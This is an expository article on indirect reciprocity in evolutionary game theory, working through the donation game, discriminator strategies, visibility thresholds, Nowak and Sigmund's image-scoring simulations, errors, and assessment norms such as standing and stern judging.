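# Discriminating strategies and the evolution of cooperation when agents see only part of each other's behaviour

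## The helping game and its three strategies

In indirect reciprocity, one person helps another, and a third person who learns of it later helps the helper. Online marketplaces depend on it in part, because sellers who dealt honestly with earlier buyers attract new ones. Biologists took up the idea because it bears on an old problem in evolutionary theory, how helping can persist among unrelated individuals who may never meet again. If helping leaves helpers worse off than refusers, refusers should leave more offspring, or attract more imitators, until nobody helps. A population may avoid this if enough of its members discriminate, helping those who have helped others and refusing the rest. But to discriminate, they need to know how others have behaved, and in most groups nobody sees all of that behaviour.

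### A single encounter

Theorists usually study the problem with the donation game. Two agents meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help at a cost c to itself, which gives the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes.

A donor who considers only the current encounter refuses, whoever the recipient is, because refusing yields 0 and helping yields −1. If every agent acts once as donor and once as recipient, and all help, each loses 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If all refuse, each gets 0. Everyone is therefore better off when all help than when all refuse, but a lone refuser among helpers gets 3, and a lone helper among refusers gets −1. This ordering of payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

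*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that the average payoff also measures cooperation. It runs from 0 when nobody helps to b − c, here 2, when everybody does, so an average of 1.4 means that donors help 70% of the time. As c approaches b, the surplus b − c vanishes and help only transfers payoff from one agent to another, so there is no shared gain for reputation to protect.

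### Three ways to play

Unconditional cooperators (often abbreviated AllC) always help, defectors (AllD) never help, and discriminators help recipients who have a good reputation and refuse those who have a bad one. Discriminators go by several names, including DISC and CondC (for "conditional co-operator"). Nowak and Sigmund (1998) built their analysis on these three strategies in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, and *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) still uses them.

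In the version that Nowak and Sigmund settled on, discriminators give the benefit of the doubt to recipients they know nothing about. A discriminator therefore begins by helping, and this first gift is "an entrance fee to the club of G-players", where G stands for good.

Four encounters illustrate the strategies. Ada and Ben are discriminators, Dev is a defector and Uma is an unconditional cooperator. Nobody has a record at the start, and everybody sees every act.

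| Encounter | Donor | Recipient | What happens | Donor's payoff | Recipient's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Dev | Dev has no record, so Ada helps | −1 | +3 |
| 2 | Dev | Uma | Dev refuses, and now has a bad reputation | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Ben | Dev | Ben knows of the refusal and refuses Dev | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ben | Ada | Ada has helped before, so Ben helps | −1 | +3 |

In this minimal example of indirect reciprocity, Ada gave up 1 to help Dev and got 3 from Ben, whom Ada had not helped. Dev missed out on a benefit of 3 in the third encounter because of what Dev had done to Uma in the second.

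After four encounters, Dev has 3, Ada 2, Uma 0 and Ben −1, so the defector is ahead. This is partly chance, since Ben never got a turn as recipient. It is also partly due to the structure of the game, because a defector stays hidden until its first turn as donor, and Dev received help before anyone had reason to refuse. Discrimination takes time to work, and it needs donors who use it. If Uma had been the donor instead of Ben in the third encounter, Dev would have received another 3, because unconditional cooperators help known defectors as readily as anyone else.

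Models assign roles differently, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Some give every agent both roles in each round, as in the calculation above, while others draw one donor and one recipient for each encounter, as in the table. Nowak and Sigmund use both conventions and report that the basic results do not change. However, discriminators need more rounds when agents get only one role per round, because each agent then takes longer to build a record.

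### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The biologist Richard Alexander gave indirect reciprocity its name. In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) describes direct reciprocity as A helping B and B helping A, whereas in indirect reciprocity the return comes from someone other than the recipient. In one of his examples, C sees A help B and later helps A. Everyone in a group with indirect reciprocity is "continually being assessed and reassessed" by past and possible future partners. Alexander credits the biologist Robert Trivers with describing the same thing in 1971 as "generalized reciprocity", but avoided that label because the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had used it for one-way giving with little or no expectation of return.

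Alexander's example continues with A helping C, so the observed act leads to an ordinary exchange between two partners. Later modellers dropped that last step. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2015), an essay on Alexander's idea, explains that the system works even if no two agents ever meet twice: C helps A, D sees it and later helps C, and so on. Tit For Tat, the best-known strategy of direct reciprocity, cannot work as intended in such a population, because it helps a partner at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move, which requires a second meeting. A discriminator uses other people's experience instead of its own, which is an advantage for anyone who deals with many partners a few times each.

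In real life, direct and indirect reciprocity operate together and can conflict. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) describes a case in which Bob has always treated Alice well, but she then notices him refusing to help others. Alice should help Bob under direct reciprocity but refuse under indirect reciprocity. Modellers usually rule out this conflict by making the large assumption that partners never meet again. Sigmund concedes that models built this way are "useful for thought experiments but far removed from reality", and doubts that Alexander would have found them relevant to evolutionary biology.

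People also pass help along without regard to reputation, as when someone holds a door for you and you hold it for the next person. Discriminators do not do this, because they look at what the recipient has done and ignore what they themselves have just received.

### Reputation and the rules that use it

An agent's reputation is how others judge its past conduct. It can be a number that rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. More often, modellers allow only two values, good and bad, and some add a third, unknown. An assessment rule turns an observed act into a new reputation for the donor, and an action rule determines whether a donor helps a recipient with a given reputation. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, call the two rules together a social norm, which is now the standard term. *The Reciprocity Gradient*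 (2026) also separates how to act from how to assess, and calls the assessment part gossip.

Discriminators help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. This action rule doesn't specify how reputations are assigned, and two populations of discriminators with different assessment rules can fare very differently. The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, which considers only whether the donor helped. Under image scoring, Ben loses his good reputation when he refuses to help in the third encounter, just as Dev lost his by refusing, although other rules excuse a refusal to someone with a bad reputation. Ben regains his good reputation by helping Ada. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) describes eBay's ratings as working much like image scoring, because they add up customers' satisfaction over six months and ignore the raters'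 own reputations.

### What it means for a strategy to win

In these models, payoffs determine which strategies spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), "evolution" here often means a change in beliefs and norms rather than genes, with people copying whatever seems to work.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a rare newcomer using any other strategy does worse. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought this concept into wide use in 1973. Defection is evolutionarily stable because, among defectors, a lone unconditional cooperator loses 1 in every round and a lone discriminator loses 1 by helping its first stranger, and neither gets anything back.

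Discriminators can also resist defectors. Suppose that nearly everyone discriminates, everyone sees everything, and each agent takes both roles in every round. In the first round, a lone defector earns 3 and each discriminator earns 2. In the second round, the discriminators refuse to help the defector because they saw it defect, so it earns 0 while they each earn another 2. Each discriminator now leads the defector by 4 to 3, and the gap widens with each later round.

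When nobody has a bad reputation, discriminators help everyone, so they earn the same as unconditional cooperators. Selection then does nothing to keep unconditional cooperators rare, and their share can drift upward by chance. For this reason, Nowak and Sigmund call discriminators evolutionarily stable only against defectors.

Since a population of defectors and a population of discriminators can both resist newcomers, the starting mixture matters, and a test with one rare newcomer cannot follow a mixture. Replicator dynamics can. Write x for the share of the population that uses a strategy, P for that strategy's payoff and P̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

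dx/dt = x (P − P̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. The speed depends on the size of that gap and on the strategy's current share. Suppose that, in a population without reputations, half always help and half never do. Helpers earn 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 and defectors earn 1.5, so the average is 1. The helpers' share changes at the rate ½ × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25 and keeps falling towards zero. The equation assumes a large population whose members meet at random. It also cannot introduce new strategies, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero until the modeller adds mutation.

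### Seeing only part

The table above supposed that everybody sees every act. Observation can fall short of that in three ways, and Dev's case illustrates each.

Dev's refusal to help Uma may go unrecorded because nobody sees it, in which case Dev's reputation stays the same. Or the refusal may be recorded, but Ben cannot access the record when Dev asks for help, so Ben faces an unknown recipient. Kim and Murase call the first case "incomplete observation" and the second "reputation fading". In a third case, Ada sees the refusal and Ben does not, so Ada considers Dev bad while Ben considers Dev good. Models that allow such disagreement have private assessment, where each observer keeps a list of opinions about everyone else. Under public assessment, everyone shares one opinion of each agent, for instance because an institution broadcasts it, as in *Institutions of public judgment established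 by social contract and taxation* (2024).

Sigmund points out that q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation in some papers and the probability that an observer sees a given act in others. Two models with the same q can therefore describe quite different situations. Here q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and is called visibility.

### The choices a modeller makes

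Anyone who builds a model of this competition, or wants to judge someone else's, has to settle the following.

1. How often a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Discriminators need a minimum of visibility, which Nowak and Sigmund put at c/b, or one third with the payoffs used here.
2. How observers judge a refusal, and above all whether they excuse a donor who refuses someone with a bad reputation.
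3. What goes unseen when information is missing: the donor's act, or the recipient's record.
4. Whether all observers share one opinion of each agent or hold their own, and what, if anything, brings differing opinions back together.
5. How donors treat strangers, and whether there is a cooperation requirement, meaning a rule that obliges some donors to help or a minimum of helping that must occur before anyone benefits.
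6. How stubbornly agents keep their strategies. Some may revise slowly when another strategy pays better, and some may never revise at all.
7. Which of these settings to vary together. A simulation that changes visibility, stubbornness and required cooperation at once can turn up combined effects, but it becomes harder to tell which setting produced them.
8. What the agents are. They may follow fixed rules that spread by inheritance or copying, or they may be language models. They may also learn by trial and error, as in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which keeps good and bad reputations and the benefit of the doubt for strangers but lets agents learn whether to help.
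9. Which human behaviour to hold the results against, since people in experiments do not always judge or help in the way that a convenient rule prescribes.

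## Calculating how much discriminators must know

Helping immediately lowers a donor's payoff by c. The donor gets something back only if a later donor discriminates and knows about the help, so helping is less worthwhile when visibility is lower. In *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) calculated the visibility below which helping no longer benefits the donor. Their other 1998 paper, in *Nature*, relies more on simulations and gives the same conditions.

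### A model with two scores

The model uses image scoring with two scores, good and bad, which depend only on an agent's last act as donor. Everyone starts with a good score. In each round, each agent is a donor or a recipient with probability ½ each. The donor knows the recipient's score with probability q, and discriminators help when they don't know the score. After each round, there is another with probability w, so agents live for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 10 rounds when w = 0.9.

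Unseen acts play no part here, and in Kim and Murase's model they leave the conditions for stability unchanged.

### What one act of help is worth

Suppose discriminators make up a share d of the population. An agent that helps loses c and then has a good score until its next decision as donor replaces it. It may be a recipient several times before then. Only discriminators who know the agent's score take it into account, so each turn as recipient is worth bqd more with a good score than with a bad one.

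The average number of such turns, r, follows from looking one round ahead. There is another round with probability w. Half the time the agent is the recipient in that round, which adds one turn and leaves the agent where it was before. Otherwise the agent is the donor, and its old score no longer matters. Hence

r = (w/2)(1 + r), which gives r = w/(2 − w).

Helping pays if

bqd × w/(2 − w) > c.

If b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, then r is about 0.82. When nearly everyone discriminates and q = 0.8, each act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and later raises it by about 1.96. An agent that always helps does so five times in an average life of ten rounds, so its total payoff is about 4.8 higher than a defector's.

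Nowak and Sigmund reach the same inequality by adding up payoffs round by round, which is a useful check for anyone writing code. A defector keeps its good score until its first turn as donor, so in round n it still has that score with probability (½)^(n−1). In that round, an agent that always helps leads the defector by

−c/2 + (bqd/2)(1 − (½)^(n−1)).

With the same numbers, the first four rounds go as follows.

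| Round | Chance that the defector still has a good score | Helper's lead in this round | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.125 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

The defector is ahead for two rounds and behind from the fourth. Weighting each round by the chance that the agents reach it and summing gives 4.8 again.

### The two conditions

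When a lone defector faces a population of discriminators, d is practically 1 and everyone except the defector has a good score, so discriminators help almost everyone. Their lead over the defector then depends on whether helping pays at d = 1, which means

bq × w/(2 − w) > c.

The fraction w/(2 − w) is always below 1, because w is. The inequality can't hold unless bq exceeds c, and this gives the condition on visibility:

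q > c/b.

The condition on the length of life takes a little more algebra. Multiplying out gives bqw > 2c − cw, so w must exceed 2c/(bq + c). Then 1 − w must be less than (bq − c)/(bq + c), and turning both sides upside down gives

1/(1 − w) > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, agents need more than 2 rounds on average at full visibility, 2.4 at q = 0.8 and 5 at q = 0.5. This threshold rises steeply as q approaches one third, reaching 11 rounds at q = 0.4 and 41 at q = 0.35. The condition q > c/b, which people often quote alone, is enough only for agents who live forever. At w = 0.9, q must exceed about 0.41.

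Nowak and Sigmund compare q > c/b with Hamilton's rule, under which altruism among relatives can evolve if the relatedness between donor and recipient exceeds c/b. In their comparison, acquaintance takes the place of relatedness. The formulas look the same, but altruists can spread even while they are rare if Hamilton's condition holds, whereas discriminators with q above c/b can at best hold a population that they already dominate.

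A similar condition holds when agents adapt by learning from their own rewards. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, discrimination among such agents is stable if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to its next reward relative to the present one. This result applies to agents who always refuse to help bad recipients and only have to learn whether to help good ones.

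A modeller who copies the threshold should also copy the rule for assigning roles. If every agent is both donor and recipient in every round, a good score lasts for exactly one turn as recipient, if there is another round. The factor w/(2 − w) then becomes w, and the minimum visibility in the example drops from 0.41 to 0.37.

### Why discriminators cannot start from rarity

Both conditions assume that nearly everyone discriminates, which is the best case for helping. The conditions are necessary because helpers who don't gain overall in this case won't gain in any other. But when discriminators are rare, d is close to zero, and so is the benefit of a good score. Better visibility can't fix this, because hardly anyone uses the information.

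Solving the inequality for d gives the smallest share of discriminators at which helping pays:

d > c(2 − w)/(bwq).

| Visibility q | Average rounds needed | Minimum share of discriminators at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 11 | none is enough |

Visibility and the share of discriminators enter the formula only as a product, so halving one has the same effect as halving the other. At q = 0.5, discriminators can maintain themselves in a population only while they make up more than four-fifths of it. Even with full visibility and endless lives, selection favours them only when their share exceeds c/b, which is a third of the population in this example. Something other than selection, such as chance in a small population or a favourable starting mixture, has to bring them to that share.

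### Adding unconditional cooperators

The threshold stays the same when unconditional cooperators are added. Under image scoring, the value of an act of help doesn't depend on who performs it or on what that agent did before. An agent who sometimes helps therefore does better than a defector if helping brings a net benefit, and worse if it brings a net loss. At the threshold, all three strategies do equally well. Below it, defectors take over, and above it they disappear, leaving a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators whose proportions depend on the initial population.

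Unconditional cooperators even do better than discriminators while some defectors remain and helping benefits the helper overall, because they never get the bad score that discriminators get for refusing to help a defector. This is the incentive problem of image scoring, which more discerning assessment rules are meant to remove.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how many agents have a good score. If u is the share of unconditional cooperators and g_n the share of agents with a good score in round n, then

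g_n = ½(1 + qd) g_(n−1) + ½(u + (1 − q)d), starting from g_1 = 1.

Anyone coding the model should take this equation from Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, because the reprint of Nowak and Sigmund's two papers leaves out the second factor of ½.

Once the defectors have gone, discriminators have nobody to refuse and earn the same as unconditional cooperators. The proportions of the two then change only by chance.

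Suppose q = 0.8 and 70% of agents discriminate. A defector who appears now does badly. If the share of discriminators drifts down to 45% before another defector appears, that defector does better than everyone around it, and defection spreads until nobody helps. Observers would not have noticed the drift, because everyone was helping everyone at both 70% and 45%. A modeller should therefore record the share of discriminators as well as the rate of helping.

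### When frequent invasions protect cooperation

Surprisingly, frequent invasions by defectors help to preserve cooperation in one version of the model. In this version, agents live for a fixed number of rounds, take both roles in every round and see everything.

In a two-round game, a player who helps in the first round loses c and gains bd in the second. A player who helps in the second round loses c and gains nothing, because the game is over. An unconditional cooperator's payoff therefore exceeds a defector's by bd − 2c. Discriminators help everyone in the first round and refuse known defectors in the second, when losing a good score no longer matters. They avoid losing c each time they refuse, so they get higher payoffs than unconditional cooperators whenever there are defectors.

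Take b = 3 and c = 1 again, and suppose that a few defectors enter a population of discriminators and unconditional cooperators.

- If more than two thirds discriminate, the defectors die out straight away.
- If between a half and two thirds discriminate, the defectors multiply at first, mostly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. As those dwindle, the defectors meet more and more discriminators and die out.
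- If fewer than half discriminate, the defectors take over.

In the middle case, the failed invasion leaves more discriminators than there were before. If the population starts with 60% discriminators and 40% unconditional cooperators, a trace of defectors grows to just under 4% of the population and then vanishes. By the end, 75% of agents discriminate, and the population is safe from the next invasion attempt. Nowak and Sigmund call this a Pyrrhic victory for the defectors, and Sigmund describes the invaders as using up the resource they live on.

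To win, defectors have to arrive after drift has carried the share of discriminators from above two thirds to below a half. Drift is more likely to get that far if defectors arrive rarely, because if they arrive often, one of their attempts will probably come while the share is between those values and push it back up. Nowak and Sigmund remark on how strange it is that a mutant can succeed "only if it occurs rather rarely".

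It is doubtful how far this carries over to other settings. With N rounds, the band runs from the solution of d + d² + … + d^(N−1) = c/(b − c) up to Nc/((N − 1)b). For ten rounds that is roughly 0.33 to 0.37, a range that drift can cross quickly. In the version with a constant chance of another round, the band disappears. Agents there have no final round in which refusing to help is sure to have no consequences for them, so discriminators lose some ground to unconditional cooperators when they repel an invasion. Anyone who finds the protective effect in a simulation should check how agents' lives end before drawing conclusions about real groups.

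The two-round version has the same equations as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two fixed partners, with Tit For Tat in place of the discriminators and a ½ probability of another round. It can therefore also serve as a test case, since a program that handles one model correctly should reproduce the results of the other.

### The simulations

For the simulations in *Nature*, Nowak and Sigmund used a finer score. It starts at 0, rises by 1 each time an agent helps, falls by 1 each time it refuses, and stays between −5 and +5. A strategy is a number k from −5 to 6, and an agent helps recipients whose score is at least k. Agents with k = −5 help everybody and agents with k = 6 help nobody. Those with k = 0 are the strictest agents who still help a newcomer.

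The program goes through the following steps.

1. Give each of 100 agents a random k and a score of 0.
2. Draw a donor and a recipient at random, and let the donor help if the recipient's score is at least the donor's k.
3. Record the payoffs, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and update the donor's score. (Nowak and Sigmund also add 0.1 in each encounter to keep payoffs from going negative.)
4. After 125 encounters, let agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Offspring inherit k and start again with a score of 0.

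With these settings an agent takes part in 2.5 encounters per generation on average. In the run that Nowak and Sigmund show, strategies with k = −1, 0, 2 and 5 had all become more common after 10 generations. By generation 20 most agents had k = −4, −1 or 0. By generation 150 almost everyone had k = 0, and the last of the other strategies died out at generation 166, though that number is specific to this run. Nowak and Sigmund found that a population without mutation always settles on a single strategy, and that more encounters per generation make a cooperative strategy (k of 0 or less) more likely to win.

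About two encounters per lifetime can be enough to sustain cooperation. This is surprising, because others can punish a defector only if it is a donor first and a recipient afterwards, and a defector with two encounters has only a one in four chance of that. The low cost of helping relative to its benefit largely explains the result. With full visibility, the two-score formula requires an average of only about 1.2 rounds when the benefit is ten times the cost, compared with 2 when b = 3 and c = 1.

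Readers who would rather start from existing code can use *Evolution of cooperation via indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Janssen, 2010), a model of this kind in the CoMSES library of computational models.

### Cycles once mutation enters

Once k = 0 has replaced every other strategy, the population can't change, because offspring copy their parents exactly. Nowak and Sigmund therefore added mutation, giving each offspring a 0.001 probability of using another strategy chosen at random. They also raised the number of encounters to 300 per generation. Cooperation then never became permanent, and the population cycled endlessly.

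For long stretches most agents had k = 0 or −1, and cooperation was high. Meanwhile, agents with k = −4 or −5 became more common by drift, because in a population of helpers they behaved no differently from the others. Eventually there were enough of them to support defectors with k = 4 or 5, and cooperation collapsed. Strict discriminators then displaced the defectors, and another long stretch of cooperation began. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional cooperators from the set of possible strategies, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

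There is some reason to doubt the return from defection to cooperation, because discriminators should lose when they are rare. In a population of 100, mutation and chance must first raise their number above the threshold. The difficulty depends mainly on c, the payoff a helper gives up. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and an average of six rounds, the two-score formula gives a threshold of about 14%, or 14 agents. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would be about 47%. A modeller who raises c should expect the population to spend far longer in the defecting phase of the cycle, and may wrongly conclude from a short run that cooperation never returns.

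### Partial observation in groups of different sizes

In another set of runs, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers updated their opinion of the donor after each encounter. Every agent kept its own score for every other agent, and gave a score of 0 to those it knew nothing about. Each generation had ten encounters per agent, so agents in small and large groups had the same number of chances to act. Nowak and Sigmund averaged the results over about ten million generations.

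| Group size | Acts by one agent that another agent sees per generation, roughly | Average share of cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 90% |
| 50 | 2 | 47% |
| 100 | 1 | 18% |

The settings determine the middle column. An agent acts as donor about ten times per generation, and eleven others learn of each act. Those eleven are more than half of the other agents in a group of 20, but only about a ninth in a group of 100. Group size therefore matters largely because it changes the share of agents who learn of each act. Larger groups would do better if the number of onlookers grew with them, or if agents had more encounters to build up a record.

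These runs support the general claim that cooperation suffers when agents see less, but they can't confirm the exact threshold, q > c/b, where c/b is 0.1 here. The number of onlookers fixes the chance that an agent sees a given act, but q starts at zero in each generation and rises as observations accumulate. Agents in these runs can also disagree about one another, which the formula leaves out.

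The percentages measure how common cooperative strategies were over time, which may differ from the rate at which agents actually helped. In a population that cycles, an average of 47% may also reflect long periods of almost universal cooperation alternating with long periods of almost none. A plot over time would distinguish this pattern from a steady level near 47%.

Partial observation also changed how much reputation was worth acquiring. Nowak and Sigmund tried strategies that help only if the recipient's score is at least k and the donor's own score is below h. When everyone saw every encounter, the most common strategy had k = 0 and h = 1, so its users stopped helping as soon as their own score reached 1. In a group of 20 with about ten onlookers per encounter, the most common strategy had k = 0 and h = 4. Only some future donors saw any one act, so agents benefited from helping more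 often than full visibility would require. Donors helped in 55% of encounters under full visibility and 57% under partial visibility. When agents looked only at their own score, helping fell below 0.1%, because nobody rewarded it.

### What happens when agents make mistakes

In the models so far, a donor who means to help always succeeds. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, let an intended act of help fail with probability ε, so that even an unconditional cooperator sometimes gets a bad score. Their agents enter the population one at a time and play both roles in each round. Cooperation is then possible only if

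q > c/(wb(1 − ε)).

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, an error rate of 10% raises the minimum visibility from 0.37 to 0.41. Defectors always win if the visibility, q, is below this minimum. The change is modest, and a modeller could almost ignore errors if this were their only effect.

But errors also change what happens above the minimum. Without them, discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn the same once defectors have gone. With them, some agents always have a bad score by accident, and discriminators refuse those agents even when there isn't a single defector in the population. If there are so many discriminators that helping pays, each refusal costs the discriminator more than it saves, and unconditional cooperators gain. If there are so few that helping doesn't pay, refusing is the better choice and discriminators gain. Selection thus moves the mixture towards the share at which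 helping exactly breaks even, which is

d = c/(wbq(1 − ε)),

or about 51% in the example with q = 0.8.

This is also the share at which defectors earn as much as everyone else. In Brandt and Sigmund's analysis, all three strategies can coexist along a line of mixtures with this share of discriminators, and no mixture has an advantage over its neighbours. Selection returns the population to the line after a small disturbance if defectors are rare, though perhaps to a different point, but if they are common, a small loss of discriminators lets defectors take over. Random shocks move the population along the line and eventually into the part where this can happen. Sigmund also concludes in a later review that cooperation can last for some time in this model but eventually breaks down.

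The outcome again depends on how agents' lives end. If all agents start together and play a fixed number of rounds, errors have the opposite effect and produce a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators that keeps defectors out. Refusing to help in the last round saves c and has no consequences, so discriminators can do as well as unconditional cooperators at a share of the population where defectors still do worse. The table compares the four versions, assuming enough visibility and enough discriminators at the start.

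| How lives end | Errors | What becomes of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of another round | None | Defectors vanish, then drift can let them return |
| Fixed number of rounds | None | The same, but frequent invasions can restore discriminators |
| Constant chance of another round | Some help fails | The mixture settles where defectors do equally well, and shocks eventually let them win |
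| Fixed number of rounds | Some help fails | A stable mixture keeps defectors out |

Brandt and Sigmund point out that synchronised rounds are easy to arrange in an experiment but unlikely in nature, where individuals are born and die at different times. A laboratory game with a fixed number of rounds may therefore make discrimination look more durable than it would be elsewhere. They mention another, more realistic assumption that also gives a stable mixture: agents learn about more of the others as they get older. Nowak and Sigmund's model excludes this because it holds q constant over an agent's lifetime.

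## Choosing how a refusal to help is judged

Under image scoring, Ben got a bad score for refusing to help Dev, just as Dev had for refusing to help Uma. Yet only refusals like Ben's stop defectors from spreading. A modeller therefore has to decide whether observers should judge the donor badly for such a refusal, and how much they must know to tell Ben's refusal from Dev's.

### Why discriminators have no reason to refuse

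With the earlier numbers (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9, visibility 0.8 and nearly everyone discriminating), helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 now and raises it by about 1.96 later. Under image scoring, it doesn't matter who the recipient is, so the same is true of helping Dev, a known defector. If Ben refuses, he saves 1 but forgoes about 1.96, which leaves him about 0.96 worse off than if he had helped.

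Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls this the scoring dilemma and lists two related faults. One is the drift towards unconditional cooperators described earlier. The other is that a single accident can start a chain of refusals, because an agent who fails to help gets a bad score, and the next donor refuses to help that agent and so gets a bad score too.

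A chain of refusals can destroy cooperation even if everyone discriminates. *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Berger and Grüne, 2014) considers donors who look at one past act of the recipient and whose intended help fails with a fixed probability. If help fails 10% of the time, the rate of helping shrinks by a tenth at each step, from 90% to 81% to 73%. After ten steps it is 35%, and eventually nobody helps.

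Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued that a donor under image scoring should care about its own score and has no reason to consider the recipient's. Based on their simulations, they attributed much of the earlier success of image scoring to random drift. Nowak and Sigmund had used 100 agents and a cost of only a tenth of the benefit. When the cost of helping is this low, chance can outweigh the small disadvantage of discriminating. A simulation in which image scoring sustains cooperation is therefore stronger evidence for selection if the result holds with more agents and a higher cost.

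In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) added errors to a mathematical model with a constant chance of another round. They found that no mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators could keep defectors out, but that cooperation was evolutionarily stable when agents used a different assessment rule called standing.

### Rules that excuse a refusal

The economist Robert Sugden described a rule called standing in 1986. Agents begin in good standing and lose it by refusing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not change their own standing. Later theorists proposed several variants, which differ only in how observers judge a donor who meets a recipient in bad standing.

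| Assessment rule | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Standing | good | bad | good | unchanged |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Staying | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

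Ben keeps his good reputation after refusing Dev under every rule here except image scoring and shunning. If Uma helps Dev after he has lost his good reputation, she keeps hers under simple standing but loses it under stern judging, where observers condemn anyone who helps a defector.

Okada writes each rule as four letters in the order of these columns, with G for good, B for bad and K for "keep". Image scoring is GBGB, stern judging is GBBG and standing is GBGK. Adding R, for reversing the donor's reputation, gives 256 possible codes, few enough for a program to test them all.

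### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa ran a larger search of this kind in 2004. They allowed both the assessment and the donor's action to depend on the reputations of both agents. The two reputations can combine in four ways, and a donor can help or refuse in each, which gives 16 action rules. Observers must judge both acts in each combination, which gives eight cases and 256 assessment rules. Together these make 16 × 256 = 4,096 social norms.

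Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for norms that are evolutionarily stable and keep cooperation high when errors are rare. They found eight, and analysed what these have in common in *The leading eight* (2006). All eight have four features:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors can become good again by helping a good recipient.

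These features don't settle how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each of the three can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms. The eight include standing, simple standing, stern judging and staying, but not image scoring, which lacks the third feature.

The action rule also matters. In the leading-eight version of standing, a bad donor helps even a bad recipient, because this restores the donor's own reputation. Nakamura and Masuda's *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (2011) reports that Panchanathan and Boyd found both this "contrite" behaviour and ordinary discrimination could be stable. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, where every action rule could compete, only the contrite version passed. A modeller who combines standing with ordinary discriminators is therefore using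 a norm outside the leading eight.

### A test for any assessment rule

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, test a norm by comparing an act's effect on the donor's payoff with its effect on the donor's reputation, which is quicker than running the norm against every rival. They assume a large population, infinitely many rounds, full visibility and public assessment.

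The first step is to find the value of a good reputation, Δv, which is how much more an agent earns over time if it is good now than if it is bad. Suppose that donors discriminate and that an agent's new reputation doesn't depend on its old one. A good agent then earns b more than a bad one each time it is a recipient before its next turn as donor. The average number of these turns, given earlier as w/(2 − w), is 1 when there is always another round, so Δv = b, the benefit of being helped once.

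Now write R for the probability that a donor has a good reputation after a given act. Discriminators are evolutionarily stable if and only if

[R(help good) − R(refuse good)] × b > c and

[R(help bad) − R(refuse bad)] × b < c.

Donors do best by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones only if the reputational gain from helping exceeds the cost when the recipient is good and is less than the cost when the recipient is bad.

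Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and observers assign the wrong reputation 5% of the time. An act that should earn a good reputation then does so with probability 0.95, and an act that should earn a bad reputation earns a good one with probability 0.05. The difference of 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

| Assessment rule | Gain from helping a good recipient | Gain from helping a bad recipient | Stable? | Rate of helping if all discriminate |
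|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2.7 | 2.7 | No | 50% |
| Simple standing | 2.7 | 0 | Yes | 95% |
| Stern judging | 2.7 | −2.7 | Yes | 95% |
| Shunning | 2.7 | 0 | Yes | 50% |

Image scoring fails because a donor gains the same from helping a good recipient as from helping a bad one. If that gain exceeds c, donors should help everybody, and if it is less than c, they should help nobody. No values of b and c therefore favour helping only good recipients. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient damages the donor's reputation, so donors always do better by refusing. They do better by helping good recipients if (1 − 2μ)b > c, where μ is the rate of wrong assessments.

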